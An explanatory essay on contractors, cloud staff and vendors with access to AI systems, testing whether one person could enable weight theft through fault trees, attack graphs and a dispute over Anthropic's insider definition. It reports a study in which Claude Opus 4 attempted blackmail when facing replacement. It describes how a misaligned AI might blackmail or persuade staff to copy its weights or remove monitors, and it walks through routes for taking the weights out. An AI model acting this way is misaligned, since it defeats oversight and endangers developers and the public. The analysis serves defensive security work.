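# Contractors, cloud providers and vendors with access to AI systems, and the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe

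## People outside the developer who can reach its AI systems

Companies that build advanced AI models depend on other organizations for much of the work. They rent computers from cloud providers, buy chips and software, pay vendors for training data and for workers who rate a model's answers, and ask outside specialists to attack a new model before its release. Many of the people who do this work have privileged access, meaning more access than an ordinary user has. They may be able to reach an unreleased model, the training data, the filters that block dangerous requests, or the machines that run the developer's systems. An outside access holder is a person with privileged access who works for or is managed by an organization other than the developer.

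A developer may want to claim that no one person, acting alone, can carry out or unlock a catastrophic action with its AI systems, such as sending a dangerous model to a terrorist group. People outside the developer who can reach those systems are relevant to this no-single-person claim. To support it, the developer needs an authority map, a record of which people can take or approve which actions. One entry might record that any of six engineers can request a copy of a model and that one of three security managers has to approve the request. A developer can fill in this map most easily for its own staff.

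Security specialists worry most about the theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up the finished model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization that interviewed 32 experts on the subject, explained that a copy is valuable because reproducing the weights from scratch takes the data, algorithms and enormous computing power of the original training run. A thief with a copy needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running models of that time at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The developer can no longer monitor or restrict what a stolen copy does.

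RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They include ordinary hacking, bribery, extortion and getting a planted candidate hired. A separate group of supply-chain attacks goes through people and companies outside the developer, using the equipment and services they provide, the code they write, or the information they hold for it.

### Where the claim comes from

In most of these scenarios a human thief does the bribing, but a more recent worry is that the AI system might do it. A manipulation attack is an attempt by an AI system to get a person to act for it through persuasion, deception, bribery or threats. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, July 2025) argues that this could happen inside the company that built the system, if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals contrary to those of its developer or users. The system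 might find compromising information about an engineer and use it for blackmail. It might promise an ambitious employee a reward, or persuade a well-meaning one that it deserves moral consideration and is wronged by the company's restrictions. It might also earn trust slowly with useful research, then ask for wider permissions in the name of further progress.

A misaligned AI system might try to persuade or pressure people who have access to it, because they can grant much of what it could want, such as a copy of itself on an outside server or fewer monitors. As evidence that a system might try this, Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test by the developer Anthropic in which its model Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. They rely on persuasion studies to judge how likely such an attempt is to succeed. In one study, GPT-4 outperformed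 human opponents in structured debates 64% of the time. In another, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

This evidence only partly supports the argument. Changing a stranger's opinion in an experiment is presumably much easier than getting a trained engineer to break a security rule and risk a career. According to the paper, nobody had yet tested a model's ability to manipulate people towards a misaligned goal such as stealing weights. The paper's judgement that models probably could not manage an advanced attack applies to those of mid-2025 and should not reassure anyone about later ones.

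The paper proposes including manipulation in the developer's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. A safety case might start from the claim that the chance of a model smuggling out its own weights is at most one in a million per year. That claim can be split into one part about hacking and another about manipulation. The developer can support the manipulation part by showing that the model lacks the skill, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.

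Tiered access is a safeguard that Dassanayake and colleagues propose to limit the damage a compromised employee can do. They take it from RAND, which describes five levels of security for model weights. The third level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. It reduces the number of people authorized to access the weights and adds multi-party authorization, which means the system blocks an action until two or more people approve it. An AI system would then have to manipulate more people to do the same harm.

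As a hypothetical example, if an AI system can win over one employee in a hundred, and a dangerous action needs two particular employees, the chance of winning over both is one in ten thousand, provided that the two attempts are independent. But they may well not be independent. The system can tell both people the same plausible story, and the second may approve because the first already has.

The no-single-person claim extends this reasoning from "more people" to "never just one". Dassanayake and colleagues do not make that claim. They provide no authority map, and they discuss employees, whose resistance to manipulation their safety case has to establish. Anyone who extends the argument to a cloud technician or a data worker at another firm has to supply evidence that it applies there.

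### Four groups outside the developer

Good security practice involves outsiders. Even the lowest of RAND's five security levels relies on the physical security of cloud providers' data centers and on commercial security products. At the third level, RAND calls for an elite external team to test the defenses, with access to design and code. It also asks that security in the supply chain match the developer's own, which depends on companies the developer does not run. Following this advice therefore leaves fewer employees able to reach the weights but more outsiders who know how they are protected.

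Developers need to protect more than the weights. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, distinguishes seven data components: training data, testing data, the models themselves, their architectures, their weights, and two kinds of software interface through which programs use them (APIs and software development kits). Each may come from a different supplier, and one supplier may have several roles. A vendor without access to the weights can still influence them by poisoning the training data, which means planting examples that teach the model something harmful. Sherman argues that access controls and encryption would not adequately deal with poisoning and that developers also need ways to filter the data. Access controls would not stop a data worker from planting harmful examples, for instance, because the worker's job is to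 write the examples.

The table shows the usual position of the four groups. Its last two columns follow from who employs whom and who issues which account, but a particular contract may set different terms.

| Group | What they can typically read | What they can typically change or approve | Who employs and vets them | Who can revoke their access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operations staff | Machine status, network traffic records and logs; also data in memory or on disk, where encryption does not keep the operator out | Hardware, the software underneath the developer's own, network settings, entry to the building | The cloud provider or its subcontractor | The provider. The developer can withdraw its encryption keys or move its work elsewhere |
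| Hardware and software suppliers | Error reports, support files, and whatever data their product handles | Updates, drivers and code libraries that run inside the developer's systems | The supplier; for volunteer-written code, often nobody | The developer can close support accounts and refuse updates. The supplier decides who may write them |
| Data vendors and contract workers | Task instructions, prompts and model answers, sometimes from unreleased models | Training examples, labels and ratings | The vendor or a staffing agency; some are self-employed | The developer on its own tools, the vendor on the vendor's |
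| External testers | Answers from unreleased models; sometimes design documents and code | Usually nothing in the live system, though some test a model with its safeguards off, and their findings can affect a release | A testing firm, university or government institute | The developer, which normally issues the account. The tester's employer decides who uses it |

The developer has the most control over external testers, whose accounts it can usually close within minutes, and the least over cloud staff. If it came to distrust a cloud technician, it could complain to the provider or take its data away, but it could not remove the technician from the building.

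### Permission, ability and the power to give orders

The words "can read" and "can change" in such a table run together three things that a developer needs to keep apart.

Authorized access is what the rules and account settings permit. For example, a data worker has authorized access to the tasks the vendor assigns. Authorized access is the easiest of the three to record because computer systems already list accounts and permissions. An authority map compiled from those lists will contain little else.

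A person has the technical ability to gain access if their position would let them do so, with or without permission. A data-center technician may have no right to look at any customer's data but still be able to open the server and attach a device. A programmer at a software supplier may have no account with the developer but still write an update that runs on the developer's machines with high privileges. RAND's list of attacks includes several of this kind, such as gaining physical access to sensitive systems and turning a minor account into a powerful one.

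Someone who can order others to use their access doesn't need an account or technical skill. A shift supervisor at a cloud provider may never log in to anything, but can tell an administrator to reset a password, and the administrator may take it for routine work. If a rule requires two approvals, but both approvers report to the same manager and do as the manager asks, an AI system can get both approvals by manipulating only the manager.

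Someone who only pretends to have authority can also gain access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecommunications company's annual study of security incidents, describes attackers who sign an employee up for a flood of spam. They then pose as the help desk on the messaging program Microsoft Teams and offer to fix the problem if the employee shares the desktop. The attackers get in without running malicious code and work from the employee's own machine, often with remote-access tools that the organization has approved.

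The effect of revoking access also depends on these differences. Closing an account ends authorized access, but the technician can still open the server, and the supervisor can still call the administrator.

### How often third parties figure in breaches

There is no public count of how often outsiders with access cause harm at AI developers. People are likely to cite a general figure from Verizon, which found third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before. Verizon's sample covered more than 22,000 confirmed breaches at organizations in 145 countries, from incidents between November 2024 and October 2025.

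"Third-party involvement" has a broad definition here. Verizon counts three situations:

- A vendor's product contains a vulnerability, or a hidden way in that attackers have planted, and they use it to reach data that the victim holds itself.
- A vendor stores the victim's data, and attackers break into the vendor's systems or use the victim's stolen account there.
- A vendor has a connection to the victim's systems, or credentials for them, and attackers come in through the vendor.

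Some breaches involve more than one vendor. In a recent campaign, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer-management platform Salesforce, and used them to take customers' data from Salesforce.

The 48% is a flawed measure of the risk from outside access holders because it mostly measures how breaches happened, not who was responsible. When a criminal gang exploits an unpatched flaw in purchased software, the breach counts as having third-party involvement even though nobody at the supplier misused any access. Verizon records the culprits separately. Outsiders with no position of trust account for 88% of breaches and internal people for 12%, while business partners are rarely the culprits. These categories also fit the question badly, because Verizon classes independent contractors as internal, which is one of several conflicting uses of "insider".

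The 48% figure is the share of successful, detected and reported breaches that involved a third party. An organization cannot treat it as its own probability of being breached. Part of the rise from 30% may come from the sample, because Verizon collected more data in bulk this year from large extortion and espionage campaigns. Verizon, however, attributes the rise to organizations' increasing reliance on outside services and software.

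AI developers would be hard to pick out in Verizon's data because it sorts victims by broad industry codes. The share of breaches involving a third party varies widely by industry, from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing. Verizon also defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data. A contractor who poisoned a training set or switched off a safeguard without leaking data would not be counted, and for an AI developer those may be among the worst cases.

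The same study also includes research by one of Verizon's data contributors, covering almost 270,000 work computers. It found that about 1 in 500 employees had opened highly compromising material on a company device, such as extremist or exploitative content, which an outsider could use to blackmail them. The rate may be different at AI suppliers, but if it were the same, a supplier with 5,000 employees would have about ten such people, and the developer would have no obvious way of learning who they were.

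## How a no-single-person claim is tested, and how missing people affect it

Whether one person could cause a catastrophe with a developer's AI systems depends on what each person can do with the access they already have, and on what further access they can gain by using it. Breach statistics cannot settle this question. A developer can turn it into an exact test.

### The claim in formal terms

Each person p starts with a set of permissions, S(p). "Permission" here covers whatever the person is able to do, with or without authorization.

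The analyst then uses rules of the form "anyone who holds permissions A and B can obtain permission C". For example, someone who can edit the list of approvers can become an approver. The analyst applies the rules to S(p), adds the resulting permissions, and repeats this until no new ones appear. The final set is the person's reach, R(p).

The catastrophe has one or more minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of permissions that together suffice to bring it about, so that without any one of them the rest are not enough. The no-single-person claim then reads:

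> For every person p and every minimal cut set M, at least one permission in M lies outside R(p).

A single person whose reach contains one whole cut set refutes it.

The analyst assumes that each person in turn, however honest or careful, does whatever an attacker wants while everyone else works as usual. But some people's usual work is to grant requests. If an approver signs every request that has a ticket number, anyone who can create a ticket can get approval, and the analyst should record that as a rule. If the approver reads the requests and refuses odd ones, an attacker has to win over a second person.

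The same definitions also give the smallest number of people whose combined permissions lead to a whole cut set, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. The no-single-person claim is that this number is at least two. Two people may reach more together than separately, because a rule may need one permission from each.

### Fault trees and attack graphs

Cut sets come from fault trees, which Bell Labs introduced in the 1960s to analyze a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. In 1981, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the classic introduction, *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues.

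A fault tree has the unwanted outcome at the top, basic failures at the bottom, and gates in between. An AND gate fails only if all its inputs fail, an OR gate fails if any input fails, and a voting gate fails if at least k of its N inputs fail. In an example that Ruijters and Stoelinga use, a computer has two processors, either of which can do the work, and both draw on the same power supply. The power supply appears twice in the tree, once under each processor, but its failure is a single event that stops both.

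In a fault tree for access, the basic events are permissions that an attacker controls. Multi-party authorization is modeled as an AND gate. If any two of six managers can together approve an action, the gate is a voting gate instead, and 15 different pairs of managers could satisfy it.

Safety engineers often look only for small cut sets, since many components are unlikely to fail together. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), a paper on nuclear plants, ranks cut sets by size alone and treats a set with one member as a single point of failure. This shortcut is unsafe for a no-single-person claim, because one administrator may hold all the permissions in a cut set of five, which makes that administrator a single point of failure. The analyst has to count the fewest people who together hold every permission in the set.

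Fault trees don't show how someone who holds one permission can get another, so security researchers model this with attack graphs. The oldest type is the privilege graph, according to the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023). Each node is a set of privileges, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever holds the first set can acquire the second. In the original drawing, some arrows stand for guessing a colleague's password or attacking them by email. Another stands for owning a program that the colleague uses, which is roughly the position of a software supplier. Ortalo and Deswarte later used the method on a small rural bank with 30 employees.

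Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik point out in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* that attackers typically break into a network by combining exploits, so checking each weakness separately is not enough. Phillips and Swiler designed the graphs in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* to cover attacks from both inside and outside the network, and to identify the paths that are most likely to succeed or take the attacker the least effort.

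The procedure for finding a person's reach assumes monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never gives up a permission once they have it. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) calls this assumption reasonable in most cases but not always applicable. In some attack graphs, every node is a state of the whole network, and many paths differ only in the order of their steps. Under monotonicity, that order no longer matters, and the graph's size grows only polynomially with the number of vulnerabilities and the number of connected pairs of machines. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) notes that analysts also no longer have to backtrack.

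To combine the two methods, the analyst uses the attack graph to find everything a person can reach, marks it all as failed on the fault tree, and works upward to see whether the top event occurs. This takes one pass per person and avoids listing the cut sets, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of basic events. It should take little computing even for thousands of people, but finding out what belongs on the map is much harder.

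### A worked example

Suppose the catastrophe is that someone copies a model's weights out of the developer's systems. The developer keeps the weights encrypted in a rented data center. To get a usable copy out, a person needs permission to read the file, the key that decrypts it, and approval to send large amounts of data out of the network. A research engineer has the read permission, a key custodian has the key, and a network security manager can approve the transfer. The developer's map contains no rule by which a person with one of these permissions could get another.

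The tree is one AND gate with three inputs, so the only minimal cut set is {read, key, approval}. Each employee can reach only one of its three members, so the claim holds, and an attacker would need all three people.

Now add a cloud engineer who maintains the machines that run the model. The engineer can read decrypted memory, where the weights sit while the model is in use, and can change the network rules that block large transfers. (Real cloud engineers may be able to do less, depending on the provider and the encryption.) The tree needs two new branches:

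weights leave = ((read AND key) OR memory) AND (approval OR network rules)

The analyst finds the minimal cut sets by multiplying this expression out into a list of alternatives and dropping any that contains a shorter one, which leaves four here. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe this as the classical method.

| How the person gets readable weights | How the person sends them out | Who can do it alone |
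|---|---|---|
| Read permission and decryption key | Approval | Nobody |
| Read permission and decryption key | Changed network rules | Nobody |
| Decrypted memory | Approval | Nobody |
| Decrypted memory | Changed network rules | The cloud engineer |

The cloud engineer alone can reach everything in the last cut set, so the claim fails. An attacker now needs one person instead of three.

To find this, the developer had to add both the engineer and what the engineer can do without read permission, a decryption key or the power to approve. Adding those actions turned one cut set into four. If the developer had added only the engineer's name to its list of people, the engineer would have passed a test against the original cut set, because the engineer has none of those three things. The provider could restore the claim by giving memory access and control of network rules to different engineers,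 as long as neither can obtain the other's permission.

### Three mapping errors

The cloud engineer is an example of a missing person. A developer may know that its provider has such engineers but not who they are, or may not know that the provider has handed the work to a subcontractor. The developer can partly solve this by mapping jobs instead of names, because the test uses only permissions. This works only if nobody holds two jobs that appear separately on the map. Otherwise the analyst will test the two jobs separately and could find each harmless, even though the person who holds both could cause a catastrophe.

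A map can also list everyone and still lack a route from one permission to another. Suppose the developer pays an outside firm to run its help desk, and a help-desk worker can reset any employee's login. The worker has none of the three permissions in the original cut set, but can reset the research engineer's login to read the file, the key custodian's to take the key, and the manager's to approve the transfer. The map lacked the rule "whoever can reset a person's login can obtain that person's permissions". Once the analyst adds it, the worker's reach contains the full cut set. A small change may fix this. If the key custodian can log in only with a physical token that the help desk cannot replace, the worker can still read the file and approve the transfer but cannot decrypt anything.

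The third error is false independence, where two safeguards look separate but can fail together. Suppose the developer now requires two managers to approve a transfer, and both log in through an identity system from the same vendor. An administrator at the vendor who can issue a valid login for any user can appear as both managers. Ruijters and Stoelinga show how to correct the tree: add the common cause as a basic event of its own and put it beside each event it affects, under an OR gate. The approval branch then becomes:

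(manager 1 OR vendor) AND (manager 2 OR vendor) = (manager 1 AND manager 2) OR vendor

The vendor's administrator can therefore give the approval alone. For this reason, *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* treats a cut set whose only member is a common cause as a single point of failure. The administrator could also log in as the research engineer and the key custodian, and would then have everything needed to take the weights.

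Software cannot find common causes by analyzing the tree, because they depend on facts that the tree leaves out. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a component and its spare that share a manufacturing defect because the same company made both. Experts have to look for such connections, in a process that Ruijters and Stoelinga call "quite informal". An expert who does not know which vendors an approver's login depends on is unlikely to find a common cause there.

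### Which way the errors point

Missing permissions can only make the map understate what a person can reach. The rules add permissions and never remove them, so a person who starts with more permissions, or has more rules to use, can reach at least as much as before. A standard fault tree has a similar property, called coherence, which means that if one set of failures brings the system down, any larger set does too. Adding a missing permission, route, person or cut set (a way to cause the catastrophe) can therefore change the test result only from pass to fail.

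If missing permissions were the map's only flaw, a developer could trust a failed test but not a pass.

Leaving outside safeguards off the map has the opposite effect. Suppose the cloud provider requires a second engineer's approval before anyone reads a customer's memory, and the developer does not know this. The true cut set is then {memory, second engineer's approval, network rules}, and the cloud engineer in the example holds only two of its three members. The developer's map would wrongly show that this engineer could cause the failure alone.

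Monotonicity can make the map too pessimistic as well. Many systems do not let the person who submits a request approve it. Someone with permission to do either must choose one for each request, but on a monotonic graph they keep both permissions and seem able to approve their own request. The analyst should be slow to dismiss this as a false alarm, though, because a person with two accounts may be able to submit a request with one and approve it with the other.

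An extra permission does no harm to an attacker's plan, because the attacker can leave it unused. Using it may do harm, as when a cloud engineer changes the network rules and sets off an alarm that stops the theft. Modeling this in a fault tree would require a NOT gate, which allows a further failure to return the system to working order. Ruijters and Stoelinga call such trees noncoherent and say that they often indicate a modeling error. Here the error would be confusing having a permission with using it. The argument about missing permissions stands as long as the tree's basic events are abilities.

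A real map probably omits some permissions and some safeguards, so the test can wrongly pass or wrongly fail the claim. A developer can therefore run the test twice. In the strict run, each outsider gets every permission they might plausibly have, and safeguards the developer has not verified get no credit. In the lenient run, the developer accepts what its suppliers say. If the claim passes the strict run, the remaining doubt is about people and routes nobody thought of. If it passes only the lenient run, it depends on facts that the suppliers know and the developer does not.

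### What the errors do to the probabilities

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 200 outside access holders each have a 0.1% chance per year of compromise, meaning that an attacker gets them to do what it wants, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one compromise is given by the formula for an OR gate:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.18

An 18% yearly chance of a compromise is alarming only if the compromised person holds a full cut set. If none of the 200 does, one compromise cannot cause the catastrophe. If five do, an attacker has about a 0.5% chance each year of compromising at least one of them. Missing even one such person leaves a 0.1% yearly chance, which is a thousand times the one-in-a-million yearly limit in the safety case that Dassanayake and colleagues sketch.

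A valid claim does not guarantee a low risk either. Suppose none of the 200 people holds a full cut set, but any two of them together do. The chance that an attacker compromises at least two in the same year is about 1.7%. In practice, only some pairs would hold a cut set, and the two people would have to act on the same plan, so 1.7% is an upper limit under the assumptions above. Still, a developer could truthfully say that no single person can cause the catastrophe even if the risk is far above one in a million.

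Wrongly treating two approvers as independent can make the risk look much smaller than it is. If each has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year and those chances are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If they are in effect the same person, the chance is 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn of this mistake with an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, which has a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.01, but the right answer is 0.1.

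Most pairs of approvers lie somewhere in between. The beta-factor model is a simple way to describe such cases, and the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's risk analysts, sets it out. It splits each component's total failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a common-cause part, βQ, and assumes that a common cause brings down every component in the group at once. Suppose β is 10%, so that one time in ten, whatever compromises one approver compromises the other too. The chance of losing both is then:

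(0.9 × 0.001)² + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, or a hundred times the figure for independent approvers. Almost all of it comes from the common cause.

Adding a third approver would hardly help. If the three were independent, the chance of losing them all would fall to one in a billion, but under the beta-factor model it stays at about one in 10,000 because the common cause removes all three. The developer would do better to reduce β, for example by having the approvers log in through different vendors' systems. With β at 1%, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000.

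The beta-factor model may underestimate the benefit of a third approver, since a real common cause might deceive two people but not the third. The NRC's own plant models use a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which estimates from past events how often exactly one, two or three components fail together. This requires a record of failures, which nuclear operators have kept for pumps and generators, but nobody appears to have a comparable record for people who approve the export of model weights. According to the NRC, the beta-factor model may be beneficial where common-cause data are limited or unavailable, which fits the AI developer's position. The 10% in the example is still a guess. It is useful for seeing how much the result depends on β, but it should not be presented as a measurement in a safety case.

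### Whether outsiders belong in a claim about manipulation

The argument so far does not depend on who the attacker is. If the attacker is an AI system that manipulates people, a developer might argue that outsiders can be left out, because the system never talks to them.

In one of the tests that Dassanayake and colleagues propose, a red team trains a substitute model to manipulate people and tests it on volunteers or on AI systems that stand in for people. The result counts as evidence only if these targets are at least as susceptible to manipulation as the most susceptible member of a reference group. The paper defines this group as the employees of the company that deploys the system.

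There are decent reasons for this choice. Employees give an internal system instructions and act on its advice, while a data-center technician may never interact with it. To approach the technician, the system would have to find out that they exist, what they can access and how to contact them. Such information about another company's staff is presumably harder to get than an internal directory. A larger reference group also makes the evidence harder to produce. A developer can survey its own employees, but it may not know how many people work for its cloud provider's subcontractors.

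But outsiders are easier to reach than this suggests. Many of them use the developer's released models at work, to write code or interpret server logs. The released model may be closely related to the internal one, but to help it, the released model would have to share its aim and recognize that it was talking to someone useful. Dassanayake and colleagues include the ability to pursue a strategy across separate instances of a model among the planning skills that an attack may need. More directly, an internal agent with internet access can email an outsider and pretend to be a customer or a colleague. It could also persuade an employee, who then passes the request to a contractor in good faith.

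Outsiders would also lack much of the protection that employees have. The paper's defenses include using a second AI system to monitor conversations for manipulation, paraphrasing the model's messages, deleting personal details from its memory, and training staff. All of these apply to exchanges between the model and employees, and the paper identifies covering every such channel as a key difficulty. A developer can monitor what its own agent sends to a supplier, but it has much less control over a conversation that continues on the supplier's side, and it cannot easily train the supplier's staff.

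Some of the paper's arguments therefore apply to outsiders better than others do. An argument that the model would never try to manipulate anyone would cover outsiders as well as employees, but according to the paper, current methods are largely insufficient to show this. An argument from safeguards applies least well, because the safeguards are designed around employees.

An argument that the model lacks the skill falls in between. It carries over if the tests included people like the outsiders in question and the standard is strict enough for the number of people the model could approach. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, for example, 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each test task. Showing this would take about 4,600 independent attempts without a success. Even then, a model that succeeded with 0.1% of people and approached all 200 outsiders once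 would have an 18% chance of winning over at least one. Bribery and blackmail are harder still to test. Dassanayake and colleagues note that experiments on human participants may not be feasible, so another AI system would probably have to stand in for the target. A developer would then have to show that the stand-in gives in at least as easily as the most susceptible technician at another company.

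On balance, outsiders belong in the claim. The no-single-person claim assumes that an attacker can win over any one person, so a developer that can prove it needs no evidence about who is easy to manipulate. For example, it doesn't need to measure a technician's susceptibility as long as the technician's reach contains no full cut set. The reference group matters when the claim fails, as it does with the cloud engineer who can read memory and change network rules. The developer then has to argue that an AI system is very unlikely to win over that engineer, and it could not show this by studying its own employees.

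## Who counts as an insider in company policies and laws

If a single cloud engineer can read memory and change network rules, the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe is false. Developers generally publish security policies but not authority maps, so outsiders have to judge from the policy's wording whether a developer guards against such an engineer. That often depends on whether the engineer counts as an "insider". In November 2025, that word became the subject of a public dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

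### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on May 14, 2025, set out a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for models such as those that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic committed to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it covered were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programs that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on zero-days (software flaws the maker does not yet know about).

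A footnote to the term "internal employees" divides insiders by their access. A "basic" insider has no lasting or temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and Anthropic promised robust controls against the risk these insiders pose. A "sophisticated" insider has that access or can request it, regardless of skill. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the standard's scope.

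This exclusion was new in version 2.2. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision and notes that the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the new protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these protections.

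The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. In the weapons scenario, the danger is that many people could use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than through theft, and it wrote that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. In the other scenario, where an AI system can automate research, the company mainly feared sabotage by the system itself, which generally does not require anyone to steal weights.

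These may be good reasons for a standard meant to stop most thieves, but they don't support the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe. That claim is false if even one employee can steal the weights alone and the theft would be catastrophic. The second reason also ignores the possibility that an AI system attempting sabotage starts by persuading someone with access to help it, as in the scenarios of Dassanayake and colleagues. A developer that excludes its most privileged insiders from a security standard cannot use compliance with that standard as evidence that no single person can cause a catastrophe.

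### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through their cloud services. He inferred from the number of regions where Claude is available that copies of its weights sit in many of the three companies' ordinary data centers.

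A senior executive at one of them could order a corporate espionage team to take the weights. The team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine, and would then have practically unlimited physical access to that machine. Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, though others dispute this. Since Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would withstand, he concluded that the company was probably violating its own policy.

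The argument fails if the thieves are sophisticated insiders, because Anthropic had excluded those. Habryka took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic, or at most one of its contractors. The text offers considerable support for this reading. The footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and Anthropic also referred to employees when it explained the exclusion. In its older ASL-2 standard, reprinted in the same document, the company put its insider risk program under "workforce" and vendor security under "supply chain".

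Habryka also reported that Claude and Google's Gemini gave the same interpretation of the policy as his, as did everyone he asked outside Anthropic, somewhere between 5 and 15 people. This is weaker evidence, because he chose the people and the chatbots' agreement shows at most that his interpretation is a natural one for someone who has only the document.

He did not think the exclusion for about ten very capable non-state groups covered the cloud companies. He argued that the theft would not need a zero-day, and that a list including Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organizations. The first argument overlooks that Anthropic described the excluded groups by what they are capable of, not by the method they use. Google and Microsoft both employ people who look for zero-days. But Anthropic's staff did not rely on this exclusion in their replies.

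Habryka did not think the theft was likely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He compared such a theft to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a large company committed fraud at enormous risk to itself. He also said that he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless and that its security commitments had long been unrealistically aggressive. He objected to a written commitment that seemed not to match what the company did.

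His scenario involves a whole team, but it is relevant to the claim that no single person can cause a catastrophe, because the team acts on an executive's orders. An attacker who won over only the executive might get the same result if the team obeyed.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. This is consistent with the policy, which requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard even in a partner's environment. Clinton added that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

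Habryka replied that if Clinton meant that none of the three providers could extract the weights, even with its executives' support, Anthropic was keeping its commitment. He remained skeptical of an assurance without details, though he accepted that publishing them might help attackers. According to Habryka, Clinton then briefly replied that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern.

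Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, took the same position in public. He said that the threat was out of scope and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. The two statements are compatible because a company can apply the controls it uses in its own offices to a partner's data center without promising that they will stop everyone who works there.

Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft before AI became far more capable. At current capabilities, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought security against most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat. He also defended using a broad category of insiders, arguing that people with authorized access are hard to guard against for similar reasons wherever they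 work, and that a company already has selfish reasons to limit their number and vet them.

Habryka objected that this made the excluded group much larger than readers would expect. He estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as sophisticated insiders under the broad reading, while he and the people he had asked had imagined 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic staff would outnumber the outsiders in the group, and that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

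Habryka and Karnofsky were counting different groups, so both could be right. Habryka counted everyone with physical or digital access to the machines, since an attacker would not care about authorization. Karnofsky counted people with permission to access the weights. The phrase "systems that process model weights" in Anthropic's footnote fits Habryka's count better. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and that, even after asking around, he did not know why the footnote was worded differently.

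With this concession, Habryka's original objection applied again. If only authorized people are sophisticated insiders, then the exclusion does not cover a data-center manager who has no authorization but can get to the machine. Karnofsky guessed, without being confident, that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

The table compares who counts as an insider under version 2.2 for three meanings of the word. A "listed group" is one of the attackers that Anthropic named, such as an espionage team or a criminal gang.

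| Person | "Insider" means Anthropic's own staff | "Insider" means anyone authorized to access the weights | "Insider" means anyone with access to the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer who can request access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud engineer with authorized access to the weights | In scope when working for a listed group | Out of scope | Out of scope |
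| Cloud technician who can reach the machines but has no authorization for the weights | In scope when working for a listed group | In scope when working for a listed group | Out of scope |

Neither side discussed a cloud technician who acts alone, or one whom an AI system has persuaded or blackmailed. On the narrow reading, this technician is not an internal employee, and one technician is not an espionage team. AI systems are not on Anthropic's list of attackers either. Habryka's reading therefore extends the commitment to the cloud companies' espionage teams but does not clearly extend it to this technician, who matters most to the claim that no single manipulated person can cause a catastrophe.

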